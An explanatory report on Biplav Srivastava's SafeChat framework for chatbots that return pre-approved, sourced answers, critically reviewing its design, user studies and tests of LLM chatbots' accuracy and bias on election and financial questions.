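# Biplav Srivastava's SafeChat framework and work on trustworthy chatbots

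## Why Srivastava wants chatbots to answer from official sources

Biplav Srivastava is a professor in the AI Institute and the computer science department at the University of South Carolina. His research group builds software to help people make decisions about matters such as voting, health and personal finance, and chatbots are a large part of that work. He focuses mostly on subjects where a wrong answer can keep someone from voting or damage their health. SafeChat, his group's framework for building such chatbots, returns answers that people approved beforehand, together with their sources.

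Srivastava argues that AI tools should draw on official information. In *Promoting AI's Safe Usage for Elections* (2026), an invited talk to an election-security meeting in Orlando, he defined this mainly as information from providers who are legally required to be accurate and timely, and whom the public can take to court if they are not. He hypothesizes that false information spreads partly because so few people try to promote official information.

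### A stored answer and a composed one

A voter in Nevada might ask a chatbot, a week before an election, whether it is too late to register. A rule-based chatbot chooses among answers and actions that people wrote or approved in advance. Its designer has stored FAQ pairs, each a frequently asked question with its approved answer. The program finds the stored question closest to the voter's wording and returns its answer. If no stored pair fits, the voter gets no answer or the answer to a different question.

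A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and composes its answers word by word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. An LLM can respond to almost any phrasing and any follow-up, but nobody has approved the sentence that the voter reads. Many of these chatbots now search the web first and add the results to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). This gives the model more recent information, but the model still composes the answer.

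Nevada has allowed same-day voter registration since 2019. CBS News reported that when researchers tested five chatbots early in 2024, four wrongly gave a registration deadline weeks before Election Day.

### The lesson from COVID-19

Srivastava's criticism of existing chatbots began with medicine. *Did Chatbots Miss Their 'Apollo Moment'?* (Srivastava, 2021) surveyed how governments, hospitals and universities used chatbots during the pandemic. By June 2020, three-quarters of US states were developing chatbots to answer questions about the disease and unemployment benefits. He concluded that most could handle only simple questions, and that the technology had missed its best chance to be useful.

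Conversational assistants already had a poor record on health questions before the pandemic. In a 2018 experiment Srivastava cites, 54 people used commercial voice assistants for medical help and completed 168 of 394 tasks. In 49 of those 168, the action the person reported could have caused harm, and in 27 it could have caused death. A review from the same year found only one randomized trial that showed a health chatbot was effective, and the benefit was a modest reduction in symptoms of depression.

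Srivastava attributed much of the chatbots' failure during the pandemic to problems outside the software itself. Developers released chatbots without enough testing, including testing with users. People did not know what would happen to their data, and US privacy law was a patchwork that gave little guidance in an emergency. Nobody had settled who was liable when a chatbot failed, as regulators had for medical devices. Most of the chatbots were also designed for people who could read English and use a smartphone with ease.

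In one of Srivastava's examples, which bears directly on what he proposed later, a journalist described the same condition to several chatbots and got opposing results, even though their makers all claimed to follow the guidance of the US Centers for Disease Control. Evidently an official source was not enough, and somebody also had to check what each chatbot did with it.

### Collate, distribute, comprehend

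*A Vision for Reinventing Credible Elections with Artificial Intelligence* (Srivastava, 2025) applies the argument to voting. It was a "blue sky" paper for AAAI-25, a leading AI conference, so it sets out a research agenda and reports few results. Its main criticism is that current AI tools neglect the data that election agencies publish.

Srivastava divides sources into two kinds. A primary source is the official body responsible for the information, such as a state election commission. A secondary source is another reputable organization used to fill gaps, such as the League of Women Voters, a nonprofit that runs the voter site Vote411. Official sources leave many gaps. South Carolina's official site had 30 FAQs in 2022 and 23 in 2024, while Mississippi's had 12, with answers that averaged nearly 120 words. No authoritative US resource gathers the answers to common voter questions in one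 place, so the criticism applies to election offices as well as AI developers.

The proposal has three technical parts:

- **Collate.** Gather common questions and their official answers, and let users decide whether to admit secondary sources. Secondary material covers more questions, but some voters may trust the result less.
- **Distribute.** Model how official information and falsehoods spread through social networks, then plan how officials, helped by automated accounts that he calls infobots, could get the official version to more people.
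- **Comprehend.** Use chatbots to make the answers easier to take in, for instance by reading them aloud, summarizing them or putting them into simpler words.

Srivastava states a formal requirement for the chatbot. Let *A* be the set of all answers in the FAQ list, and *A*<sub>DNA</sub> the set of "do-not-answer" responses, the planned refusals. Whatever the user types at turn *i*, the response *s<sub>i</sub>* must belong to *A* ∪ *A*<sub>DNA</sub>. A system that meets this condition can never invent a deadline, but it can still pick the wrong answer from the list or return one that is out of date. The condition is also hard to reconcile with the third part of the plan. Reading an approved answer aloud doesn't change it, but an answer rewritten in simpler words or slang is no longer a member of *A*. Srivastava asks for a "provable guarantee" of accuracy here without showing how a reworded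 answer could have one.

In his earlier COVID-19 article, Srivastava warned developers not to build a chatbot where a web page would do, such as when someone who knows their location wants the nearest hospital. By that standard, a voter who can read a list of 12 questions may not need a chatbot either. A chatbot is easier to justify for people who would struggle with the official page, and Srivastava has concentrated on first-time voters and people over 65.

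Besides the technology, Srivastava wants a community of researchers, officials and journalists, called PROMISE (PROMoting AI's Safe usage for Elections). He forms its core with a security researcher, a journalism dean and a business scholar from Estonia. Workshops at AI conferences in 2021, 2023 and 2024 came before it, and a book followed in 2025.

### Would better information raise turnout?

Srivastava's stated goal is to raise voter participation by at least 5%, compared with the 1–2% he thinks is possible with current mobilization methods. He does not specify whether he means percentage points. He reasons that people stay home partly because they lack reliable information, so providing it will lead more of them to vote. He called this a hypothesis in 2025, and in the 2026 talk he again presented the link between technology and participation as a hypothesis.

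In the most relevant experiment, described in Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, researchers recruited 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign. Some used an AI voter guide that drew on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site, and the others used whatever source they preferred. Those with the guide reported a stronger intention to vote. *A nonpartisan source grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), a summary of the same work, adds that the guide's users found its information unbiased. These results are encouraging, but they concern intention rather than turnout, and many people who intend to vote do not. Ballotpedia is also a secondary source in Srivastava's terms, so the experiment supports grounding a chatbot in vetted material more than it supports using official material in particular.

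Lack of information may not be the main constraint on turnout, judging by some of the figures in the 2025 paper. Mississippi's turnout was 59.9% in the 2020 general election and 31.1% in 2022, when, as Srivastava notes, there were few big names on the ballot. That difference is much larger than any effect he hopes for from chatbots. The state also had no online registration, which is an obstacle even for well-informed voters. Older Americans turn out at some of the highest rates even though some of them are unsure how to register or where to vote.

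So the 5% is best read as an aspiration. Accurate answers are useful even if it isn't reached, because one wrong date can keep someone who has already decided to vote from voting.

### General-purpose chatbots in 2024

For the 2024 elections, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would defer election questions to FAQs curated by people. Srivastava found this "particularly disappointing for AI", given how well the model answered questions on other subjects. Although his own recommendation is similar, he objected that the companies had stepped back from the problem when they could have built something on the official data.

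Tests that year suggest that caution was justified. The journalist Julia Angwin and the Princeton professor Alondra Nelson put voters' questions to five leading models. Half of the responses were inaccurate and more than a third were incomplete or harmful, according to Northeastern University's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election*. The original report, AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), rated 13% of the responses as biased. GPT-4 did best by a clear margin. Claude was inaccurate nearly half the time, and Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral more than 60% of the time, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. Developers have since replaced all of these models several times.

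### What changed by the 2026 midterms

In *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, Nix (2026) described Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude as opening up to questions about the midterms. ChatGPT was already answering basic ones when researchers tested it in October 2025. In June 2026 Srivastava was still telling election officials that AI companies were "missing in action", citing OpenAI's 2024 announcement, but that criticism was out of date by then.

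AI answers to easy election questions have improved a great deal. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries on questions such as how to register and when the election was. In autumn 2025 the error rates were 8.2% and 6.9%. In January and February 2026 the researchers found no errors in 402 responses. That result somewhat overstates the systems' accuracy, because partway through the second round Google began to return bare lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election site in only 39.4% of its answers.

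Chatbots did worse on harder questions. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June 2026 on the voting rules of ten states, several of which had recently changed those rules. In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 89% and Meta's Muse Spark at 61%. Another 12% were outdated or plainly wrong, and most of the rest left out something a voter needed. In Spanish, 55% of answers were accurate and complete. The researchers deliberately chose difficult states, so these figures are not national averages, and they ran each question only once.

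Other tests from the year found widely varying error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' election answers contained a factual error. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) described the largest study, which covered 151,872 answers from seven platforms. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes NPR's coverage, reported that in the study's October data, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, and ChatGPT's one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed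 parts of the findings.

The chatbots did worst when the answer depended on where the voter lived. For the Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. The guides left out the congressional district 48% of the time. Of those that named one, 22% named the wrong one and so offered people candidates they could not vote for.

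AI tools now seem to neglect official data much less than Srivastava's paper suggests. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 60% of the citations in answers to ordinary voter questions were to government sites. A higher share of government citations did not go with better answers. The two most accurate models were GPT-5.5, with 95% of its citations to government sources, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, with only 38%. Looking something up did seem to matter, since only a third of the answers without any citation were complete.

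His complaint about the data has held up better. Arizona gives voters five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days, and de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information was hard to find. When official information is thin or scattered, chatbots draw on other material. Schaul and Duncan traced one wrong district in a ChatGPT guide to a site whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop" and whose content was largely AI-generated.

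His objection that LLMs cannot guarantee a correct answer also holds, since even GPT-5.5 fell short on about one question in nine. A rule-based chatbot with the current Arizona rule in its list would give the right deadline to every voter whose question it matched. But if nobody had updated the entry after the law changed, it would give all of them the wrong deadline. Voters also can't find out which district a particular house is in from a list of FAQ pairs, however well kept.

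## How SafeChat selects, sources and withholds answers

SafeChat is a set of open-source tools that turns a designer's file of approved questions and answers into a chatbot. Srivastava, Lakkaraju and colleagues put the code on GitHub in 2024 and described the design in *SafeChat* (2025). *On Safe and Usable Chatbots for Promoting Voter Participation* (Muppasani, Pallagani and colleagues, 2022) describes two election chatbots built with an earlier version.

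### Three stored sets and a threshold

Everything the chatbot can return comes from a dataset *D*, which has three parts:

- *D<sup>S</sup>*: FAQ pairs on one subject, such as elections.
- *D<sup>I</sup>*: general dialogue that any chatbot can reuse, such as greetings and farewells.
- *D<sup>A</sup>*: questions to avoid, each with its planned refusals.

In symbols, *D* = *D<sup>S</sup>* ∪ *D<sup>I</sup>* ∪ *D<sup>A</sup>*. The chatbot compares a user's message *u* with a stored question *q* using a distance function δ, which is small when the two are similar. It may return the answer to *q* only if δ(*u*, *q*) ≤ ε, where ε is a threshold.

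Suppose, as an invented example, that "What day do people vote?" lies at a distance of 0.2 from the stored question "When is the general election?" The user gets the date if the threshold ε is 0.3, but not if it is 0.1. With a higher threshold, the chatbot can answer more questions but also accepts more wrong matches.

Srivastava and colleagues give no formula for δ and no value for ε. Their definition assigns a response to every possible message but doesn't specify the response when no stored question is close enough.

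An answer can be fixed text or the result of an approved call to a live data service, such as one that supplies the current temperature. Srivastava's election paper required every response to be on a list. Live calls relax that requirement, because the designer approves the service in advance but nobody approves each value it returns.

### From a CSV file to a trained chatbot

The designer starts with a CSV file, a simple kind of spreadsheet, that holds the questions, the answers and their sources. Only this file has to change from one subject to the next. Muppasani and colleagues used the same design for South Carolina and Mississippi. The design was also the basis of Garnet n Talk, a chatbot about the University of South Carolina that won a prize at a 2024 hackathon, according to *Collaborative Assistants*, the project page of the research group AI4Society.

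SafeChat gives each question an intent, a label it uses to find the stored answer. It removes very common words such as "the" and "is" and builds the label from a sequence of up to five of the remaining words. "When is the 2024 General Election?" would become something like "2024 general election". "How do I register to vote?" and "Where do I register to vote?" could both become "register vote". If so, the software changes one label to keep them distinct.

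An FAQ page words each question one way, but users will word it in many others. SafeChat therefore uses T5, a Google language model, to write several paraphrases of each question. (The 2022 version used a different model and produced three paraphrases per question.) Rasa, the open-source chatbot software SafeChat is built on, then trains on these examples to recognize the intent behind a user's question.

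T5 generates only training questions, so users never see its text, but a bad paraphrase can still lead to a wrong answer. If T5 turned "Can I register by mail?" into "Can I vote by mail?", Rasa would learn to answer a question about voting with the rules for registration. Srivastava and colleagues do not describe any human review of the paraphrases.

### Two questions to three engines

When a message arrives, Rasa splits it into words or parts of words and converts these into numbers. A classifier picks the most likely intent, and another component looks for specific details in the message. Rasa then selects the response that its rules assign to that intent. SafeChat also checks the message for sentiment, abusive language and requests for personal information about other people. The SafeChat paper doesn't explain what the chatbot does when a check finds one of these.

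In *Disseminating Authentic Public Messages using Chatbots*, Gupta, Nagpal and colleagues demonstrated the process with ElectionBot-SC, a SafeChat chatbot for South Carolina voters. Users can switch between three engines: SafeChat, Google Search and Mixtral 8x7b, an LLM from the French company Mistral. The researchers asked each engine the same two questions.

The first question was "When is the 2024 General Election?" SafeChat matched it to an FAQ pair and returned the date with its source. Google Search also found the date. The second question was "Are Republicans going to win the elections?" SafeChat matched it to an entry in its set of questions to avoid and declined to answer, while Google returned irrelevant results. Mixtral answered both questions correctly and without bias, but added unrequested speculative details.

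Gupta and colleagues conclude that SafeChat gave the most concise and correct answers. It was the most concise, but all three engines got the date right, so the demonstration is better evidence of control over the output than of accuracy. The researchers also chose both questions, and SafeChat had a stored entry for each. By comparison, de la Fuente and colleagues collected 400 responses from every model in their 2026 chatbot test for the think tank ISD. Mixtral was also a weak model to compare against, as the AI Democracy Projects' test had shown.

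### Source labels and summaries

SafeChat's provenance tracker takes the source from the CSV file and attaches it to the answer. ElectionBot-SC then labels the answer as coming from a primary source, a secondary source or a mixture.

This is a stronger link than an LLM's citation usually provides. An LLM can cite a page that doesn't support its sentence, whereas SafeChat returns the stored text with the source that the designer recorded for it. But if the designer copied an answer badly or entered the wrong web address, the tracker would pass on the mistake.

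Official answers can be long, so users can ask for an extractive summary, which contains only text from the approved answer. This avoids a problem that Srivastava's election paper left unsolved, which is how to guarantee a reworded answer. But a summary can mislead by omission. If it keeps a deadline but drops an exception in the next sentence, it is wrong for anyone the exception covers.

The SafeChat paper also lists support for other languages among the framework's services, but its plans for future work describe the restriction to English text as a current limitation.

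### What the confidence colors measure

Beside each SafeChat answer, ElectionBot-SC shows a confidence score with a color:

| Engine | Label | Color |
|---|---|---|
| SafeChat | Score of 0.9 or higher | Green |
| SafeChat | Score from 0.7 to 0.9 | Orange |
| SafeChat | Score below 0.7 | Red |
| Google Search | "Unsure", with the result's rank | Always orange |
| Mixtral 8x7b | "Unknown" | Always red |

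The colors are not comparable across engines. A red answer from SafeChat has a weak score, but Mixtral's answers are red because they have no score, even when they are correct.

Srivastava and colleagues do not define the score. It is presumably Rasa's confidence in the intent it has chosen. *Confidence and Fallback Intents*, a page from an older version of Rasa's documentation, says this number roughly describes how similar the message is to the training examples and is not a true probability of being correct. One standard Rasa configuration usually produced very low scores and another very high ones, so the meaning of 0.9 depends on the setup. Rasa advises developers to choose a cutoff by comparing the scores of correct and incorrect predictions on test questions. Srivastava and colleagues report no such comparison for 0.7 or 0.9.

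Even a well-calibrated score would give only the probability that the software had found the right stored question. A user who typed that question word for word could get a green label on an answer that had expired months earlier.

The published accounts of what happens to weak matches don't quite agree. Muppasani and colleagues wrote that the chatbot uses its do-not-answer strategy whenever it isn't confident, and Gupta and colleagues wrote that it responds only when it recognizes the intent "with high confidence". Yet the interface has a red label for scores below 0.7, which suggests that some weakly matched answers reach users. Recent versions of Rasa let developers set a threshold below which the chatbot sends a default message or asks the user to clarify. None of the SafeChat papers gives a value for this threshold. It probably matters more than the colors, because a voter can look elsewhere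 after a refusal but may act on a wrong answer even when it's labeled red.

### Planned refusals

A do-not-answer strategy is for questions that the designer considers sensitive or harmful. Srivastava and colleagues give the example "Whom should I vote for?", and the 2022 paper has one about whether the current president is doing a good job. Each question to avoid has several possible responses, and each response has a probability. An invented entry for "Whom should I vote for?" might look like this:

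| Response | Probability |
|---|---|
| "I am unable to answer that question." | 0.7 |
| "Did you mean to ask who is on the ballot?" | 0.2 |
| A winking emoji | 0.1 |

The chatbot picks a response at random using these probabilities, which must sum to 1, so about seven users in ten would get the plain refusal. Designers can fix the probabilities for the whole system or let them change during use. The stated purpose of the randomness is to "maintain curiosity". A joke could go badly wrong in a chatbot about HIV, but the designer can set the probability of a joke to zero. The authors report no test of whether users like the variety or realize that the refusal is deliberate.

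The chatbot recognizes questions to avoid the same way it recognizes any others, by matching them to stored examples. If nobody listed a harmful question, the best outcome is that it matches nothing well and the user gets a default message. It may instead match an ordinary FAQ, and the user would get that answer. SafeChat can't give instructions for intimidating voters, because nobody has stored any. But if a voter wrote that someone was threatening them at their polling place, the chatbot could reply with the opening hours.

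### Approved text can still be the wrong answer

The most awkward failure is a correct, sourced answer to a different question. For example, a voter who has missed the deadline might ask "Can I still register?" and the classifier might pick "How do I register?" The reply would be the election commission's text, with a primary-source label and perhaps a green score, but the voter may conclude that there is still time. The reply would also satisfy SafeChat's formal definition if the two questions are close enough under δ.

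Stored answers can also go out of date. In his 2026 talk, Srivastava warned that when anyone other than the official source passes on information, someone has to check that it is current and accurate. This applies to SafeChat because its CSV file is a copy of the official page. The South Carolina chatbot kept seven answers from 2022 that were missing from the state's 2024 FAQs, though all seven may still have been correct. SafeChat's authors don't describe an expiry date for stored answers. A live data call avoids outdated copies but passes on any error in the service.

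The official source may itself be mistaken. SafeChat doesn't test for this, because its authors assume that the designer has chosen reliable sources.

### Citations can raise trust too far

A visible source should help users catch such errors, but only if they check it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people recruited online ask a GPT-4-based chatbot ten questions of their own. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some people's citations were relevant web pages, while others' were random links from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

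The average rating was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, the researchers estimated that relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust. The evidence for this is weaker than for relevant citations, because they report no separate significance test of the 0.13-point gain. They also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten.

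Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10%. Checking meant moving the mouse over a citation to see the web address, so they may have read the cited pages even less often. When participants checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. Surprisingly, seeing an irrelevant link didn't noticeably lower their trust in later answers.

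SafeChat's source labels show where an answer came from more accurately than even the relevant citations in this experiment, which came from a Google search after GPT-4 had written the answer. But most users would not discover the difference. Srivastava and colleagues intend the labels and colors to give people confidence in SafeChat's answers and make them more critical of the other two engines. The experiment suggests that this could backfire when SafeChat matches a user's query to the wrong question, because an official source would make the wrong answer more convincing.

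### SafeChat's assessment of its own risks

The SafeChat paper includes a self-assessment based on a risk matrix and nine steps that Nandhini Swaminathan and David Danks originally adapted for facial recognition from guidance by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the matrix, the authors classify the responses as transparent, since anyone can trace them to a source, and classify the software that interprets the user's message as a black box. They rate the system's autonomy as medium because it makes live data calls. This is a fair description, and wrong matches arise in the software they classify as a black box.

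The authors comment specifically on SafeChat for only four of the nine steps, and one of these comments is the assumption that the designer uses validated data. For the step on accuracy, errors and bias, they repeat the instruction to evaluate them but give no result. They also write that SafeChat collects no personal data, but its optional logging stores whole conversations, which may well include personal details that users type in.

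The matrix lists no regulatory requirements, but some jurisdictions impose them. *SafeGenChat*, a paper by Aydin, Lakkaraju and colleagues on a successor system, points out that the EU's AI Act requires providers to make users aware that they are dealing with an AI.

### Trust ratings in 2020 and in SafeChat

Srivastava helped design a more thorough assessment before SafeChat existed. *Personalized Chatbot Trustworthiness Ratings* (Srivastava, Rossi and colleagues, 2020) describes a method meant to let a neutral party rate a chatbot without access to its training data. Separate programs would rate the risk of bias, abusive language, information leakage and overly complex conversation as low, medium or high. The method would then combine the four ratings according to what a particular user cares about.

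The paper's worked example has a user who cares most about bias and least about information leakage. Each issue gets a weight of 4 minus its rank:

| Issue | Risk | User's rank | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Low | 1 | 3 |
| Abusive language | Medium | 2 | 2 |
| Conversation complexity | Medium | 3 | 1 |
| Information leakage | High | 4 | 0 |

"Low" gets 3 points, "medium" gets 2 + 1 = 3, and "high" gets none. The method breaks ties in favor of the higher risk, so the overall rating is medium. With these weights, the issue a user ranks last never counts, so this chatbot would get the same rating even if it leaked everything it was told.

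The researchers defined four user profiles, such as one for people who care most about privacy, and surveyed 51 people about them. A majority agreed with the order of priorities in each profile. The researchers applied the method to four collections of conversations, which they used in place of chatbots. It rated conversations about restaurant bookings as low risk for users concerned with fairness, medium for those concerned with conversational style and high for those concerned with privacy. The method's last step repeats the rating with different models, training data or users to see whether it changes, but the researchers could vary only the users.

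The ratings depend on checking programs that make mistakes. One gave a message an abuse score of 0.5 out of 1, apparently because the writer had typed "hoe" instead of "how". The four issues also don't include accuracy, so a polite, unbiased chatbot could get a good rating even if it gave every voter the wrong date. Some survey respondents suggested adding accuracy.

SafeChat implements very little of this method. In the 2025 paper, Srivastava and colleagues list sentiment, abusive language and bias as possible dimensions of a trust rating, but mark only sentiment as supported. Sentiment wasn't one of the four issues in 2020. They describe no user profiles or combined rating for SafeChat. The group claims more in its public descriptions. AI4Society presents SafeChat's chatbots as evaluated for fairness, robustness and appropriateness, and in June 2026 Srivastava listed automated ratings for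 abusive language and bias among SafeChat's key capabilities. The group has compared a personal-finance chatbot with LLMs for bias, but the 2025 paper contains no automated trust rating of any chatbot built with SafeChat.

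## What tests with voters and in personal finance found

In late 2022, seven older voters became the first people to try the group's election chatbots. Since then, the researchers have surveyed users at one university and compared a personal-finance chatbot with ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. None of these tests shows whether people do better with a SafeChat chatbot than with the FAQ page its answers come from.

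### Older voters in two states

Muppasani and colleagues built their prototypes for South Carolina and Mississippi because voting is relatively hard there. One index ranked Mississippi the second-hardest state to vote in and South Carolina the eighth-hardest. Both chatbots ran on the web and on Amazon's Alexa, which was for people who would rather speak than type.

Two focus groups of older adults discussed the South Carolina chatbot. The first had two long-time voters and met on October 28, 2022, and the second had four people at a senior center and met on December 7. One Mississippi voter tried that state's chatbot on November 17. Only the first group took part before the general election on November 8.

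The participants said they look for five kinds of information: voting procedures, places, times, candidates and ballot propositions. The researchers concluded that the official FAQs covered only procedures. They don't explain how they sorted the FAQs, and South Carolina's ten topics included polling and candidate information, so the FAQs may cover more than one of the five kinds. Election offices could not cover all five just by writing more FAQs, because a voter's polling place and candidates depend on their address.

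After trying the chatbot, the Mississippi voter still preferred to get voting information in person from government officials, and said that few older people had the technology or the skills to use it. This is only one person's view, but older voters are one of the groups the chatbots are meant for. Muppasani and colleagues concluded that the technology was needed, but their sessions are stronger evidence of older voters' need for more information than of their need for a chatbot.

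### Voter FAQs from all 50 states

Rawte, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Do Voters Get the Information They Want?*, extended the work on official FAQs to the whole country. Srivastava is one of the authors. They collected questions and answers from state election sites and the League of Women Voters, and gave each state a FAQ Information Quality Score (FIQS). The version for voters is an average of four measures:

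FIQS<sub>voter</sub> = 0.25 × (readability + summarization + sentiment + topics)

The summarization measure compares a summary of each answer with its question to estimate whether the answer is relevant. The sentiment measure rates how positive or negative the wording is. A version for developers adds a fifth measure, how well the material works with an LLM, and gives each measure a weight of 0.2.

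The average voter score was 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Six states, including California at 0.70, were at least one standard deviation above the average, and four, including Georgia at 0.13, were at least one below. Georgia's answer about the registration deadline first says people can register at any time, then adds that they must do so 30 days before an election to vote in it.

The score is a poor guide to how useful a state's FAQs are. Its topic measure depends heavily on the number of FAQs, so Michigan came first with 123 and Mississippi last with the fewest. Georgia's FAQs were among the easiest to read and California's among the hardest, yet California scored far higher overall. The researchers ranked states with more positive wording as leaders on sentiment, but advised states to keep their wording neutral. They didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a wrong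 deadline in clear language could score as well as the right one. The data also seems to contain at least one copying error, since Maryland and Minnesota have identical counts and text lengths.

The basic counts are more informative. The researchers found 135 question-and-answer pairs on Michigan's official site but only four each on Arkansas's and Wisconsin's. They recommend at least 50 questions on five or more topics, and by their own counts 18 states had at least 50 official questions. Their analysis sorted the material into eight topics, none of them about ballot propositions. The one topic about candidates seems to be mostly about filing to run for office. These gaps fit what the older voters said about missing information.

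### Where ElectionBot-SC's 41 answers came from

South Carolina's official FAQs were too few for a useful chatbot, so Srivastava and colleagues combined three sets for the 2024 election:

| Source | FAQ pairs |
|---|---|
| Official page, September 2024 | 23 |
| Official page, October 2022, missing from the 2024 page | 7 |
| Vote411 | 11 |
| **Total** | **41** |

The researchers kept the seven older pairs because they considered them still relevant. An election office may drop an answer because the law has changed or because it has redesigned the page, but in both cases it no longer publishes that answer as current guidance. Srivastava's argument from the provider's legal duty is much weaker for text the provider has taken down.

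"Official" could therefore mean that the commission wrote an answer or that it still stands behind it. All 30 of the commission's answers are official in the first sense, but only 23 are clearly official in the second. ElectionBot-SC has no separate source label for answers that used to be official. A voter who followed the source link for one of the other seven might not find the answer there. Showing the date the answer was copied, or linking to an archived version of the page, would make its status clear.

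### The 2024 user study

ElectionBot-SC's main user test ran from September 19 to October 4, 2024, and drew 47 responses at one South Carolina university. According to Gupta and colleagues, the chatbot's users there included students (some of them first-time voters), staff and faculty.

The survey had four preset election questions that ElectionBot-SC had answers for. Respondents rated how well each question matched their information needs and how accurate the answer seemed. They could then ask a question of their own and rate that answer too. The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

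| Rating | Average |
|---|---|
| Relevance of the preset questions | 3.06 to 3.26 |
| Perceived accuracy on the preset questions | 3.92 to 4.34 |
| Perceived accuracy on the respondent's own question | 3.19 |

Srivastava and colleagues write that participants generally found the preset questions relevant, but the average relevance ratings were only just above the midpoint of 3. So the chatbot did well on preset questions, which participants had no strong need to ask, but much less well on questions they chose themselves.

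The chatbot may have scored lower because it had no answer, matched the question to the wrong FAQ pair, or correctly declined to say whom to vote for. The researchers don't report how often each of these happened, so it's unclear from the score whether they should add more answers, improve the matching or explain refusals better.

Many respondents found the chatbot useful but wanted clearer source attribution and better accuracy, for instance through more data sources. Others asked for more personalized and detailed responses. The request for clearer attribution is notable because tracing answers to their sources is one of SafeChat's main advertised features.

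### Why perceived accuracy is not accuracy

Someone who asks for a registration deadline usually doesn't know it, so they can't tell a correct date from a plausible wrong one. Their rating may reflect how official or confident the answer looks, and they may mark down a correct answer that is short or unwelcome. To measure accuracy, the researchers would have needed someone who knew the election rules to grade each response.

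*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) describes a lab study whose 64 participants seemed insensitive to the quality of an LLM's financial advice. They were more satisfied with a chatbot that had an extroverted persona, even though it gave worse advice. SafeChat has no such persona, but its users have the same difficulty judging answers on a subject they don't know well.

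Srivastava and colleagues also report that all the accuracy scores on the preset questions were statistically significant in a chi-square test, but they don't say what they tested the scores against. The usual version of the test would show that the ratings were not spread evenly over the five options, which isn't evidence that the answers were correct.

The study had no control group, so the average rating of 4.34 has no baseline. Respondents might have rated the commission's own page just as high or higher. ElectionBot-SC included Google Search and Mixtral as alternatives, but the researchers report no user ratings for either. The study also can't show whether the chatbot taught people anything or made them more likely to vote, which is Srivastava's larger goal.

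The group also planned a randomized trial, a stronger test than the survey. On the University of South Carolina's *ElectionBot-SC* project page, it invited people to join both. The 2025 SafeChat paper reports only the survey and lists randomized trials as future work.

### SafeFinance, ChatGPT and Bard in 2023

SafeFinance is a SafeChat chatbot that answers questions from the FAQs of Discover, Mastercard and Visa. *LLMs for Financial Advisement* (Lakkaraju, Jones and colleagues, 2023) tested whether SafeFinance, ChatGPT and Bard changed their answers when a user's name implied a different race or gender.

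The researchers put a sentence such as "My name is Tanisha" or "My name is Harry" before each of four questions about credit cards. Using eight names and a version without a name made 36 questions for each chatbot and 108 answers in all. They asked the questions once with a link to the source and once without.

To compare two answers, they used the Jaccard distance, which is the share of items that appear in only one of two sets:

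*d*(*A*, *B*) = (|*A* ∪ *B*| − |*A* ∩ *B*|) / |*A* ∪ *B*|

For text, the items are typically words. Identical answers have a distance of 0, and answers with no words in common have a distance of 1. The measure does not account for meaning. "Make the purchase now" and "Never make the purchase now" share four of five words, so their distance is 0.2. "Wait until next month" and "Hold off for a few weeks" have a distance of 1, though the advice is nearly the same.

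SafeFinance's distance was always 0. ChatGPT's and Bard's answers varied across names, and varied more without a source link. Lakkaraju and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither chatbot showed significant bias when it had a link. They also considered it unfair to compare the two with SafeFinance in the test without links, because SafeFinance still had its source. Srivastava and colleagues put the result more strongly in the later SafeChat paper, writing that both chatbots added information based on the race and gender implied by the names.

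The experiment can't establish that the names caused the differences, because LLM chatbots often word an answer differently when someone repeats the same question. The researchers apparently asked each version only once per test, since they collected 108 answers in total, so they couldn't measure this variation. They could have asked Harry's question ten times and checked whether Tanisha's answers differed from Harry's more than Harry's differed from one another.

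The chatbots they tested are long out of date, but later studies have found demographic differences in financial advice. The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes a test in which researchers gave seven chatbots three scenarios and changed only the person's race and gender. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans than for men and white people. All seven recommended the same 4% withdrawal rate for everyone's retirement savings.

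*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The model estimated higher income and gains for men than for otherwise identical women. These differences consistently favored men, so random variation in wording is unlikely to explain them. The gap in total resources shrank sharply when the researchers added the person's district, which suggests that the model had relied on gender partly because it lacked other information. Adding caste did not reduce the gap.

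### What identical answers can leave unfair

SafeFinance is consistent by design, because it returns the same stored text for every version of a question that matches the same FAQ pair. The experiment therefore tested only whether the names affected the matching, and with these four questions they didn't.

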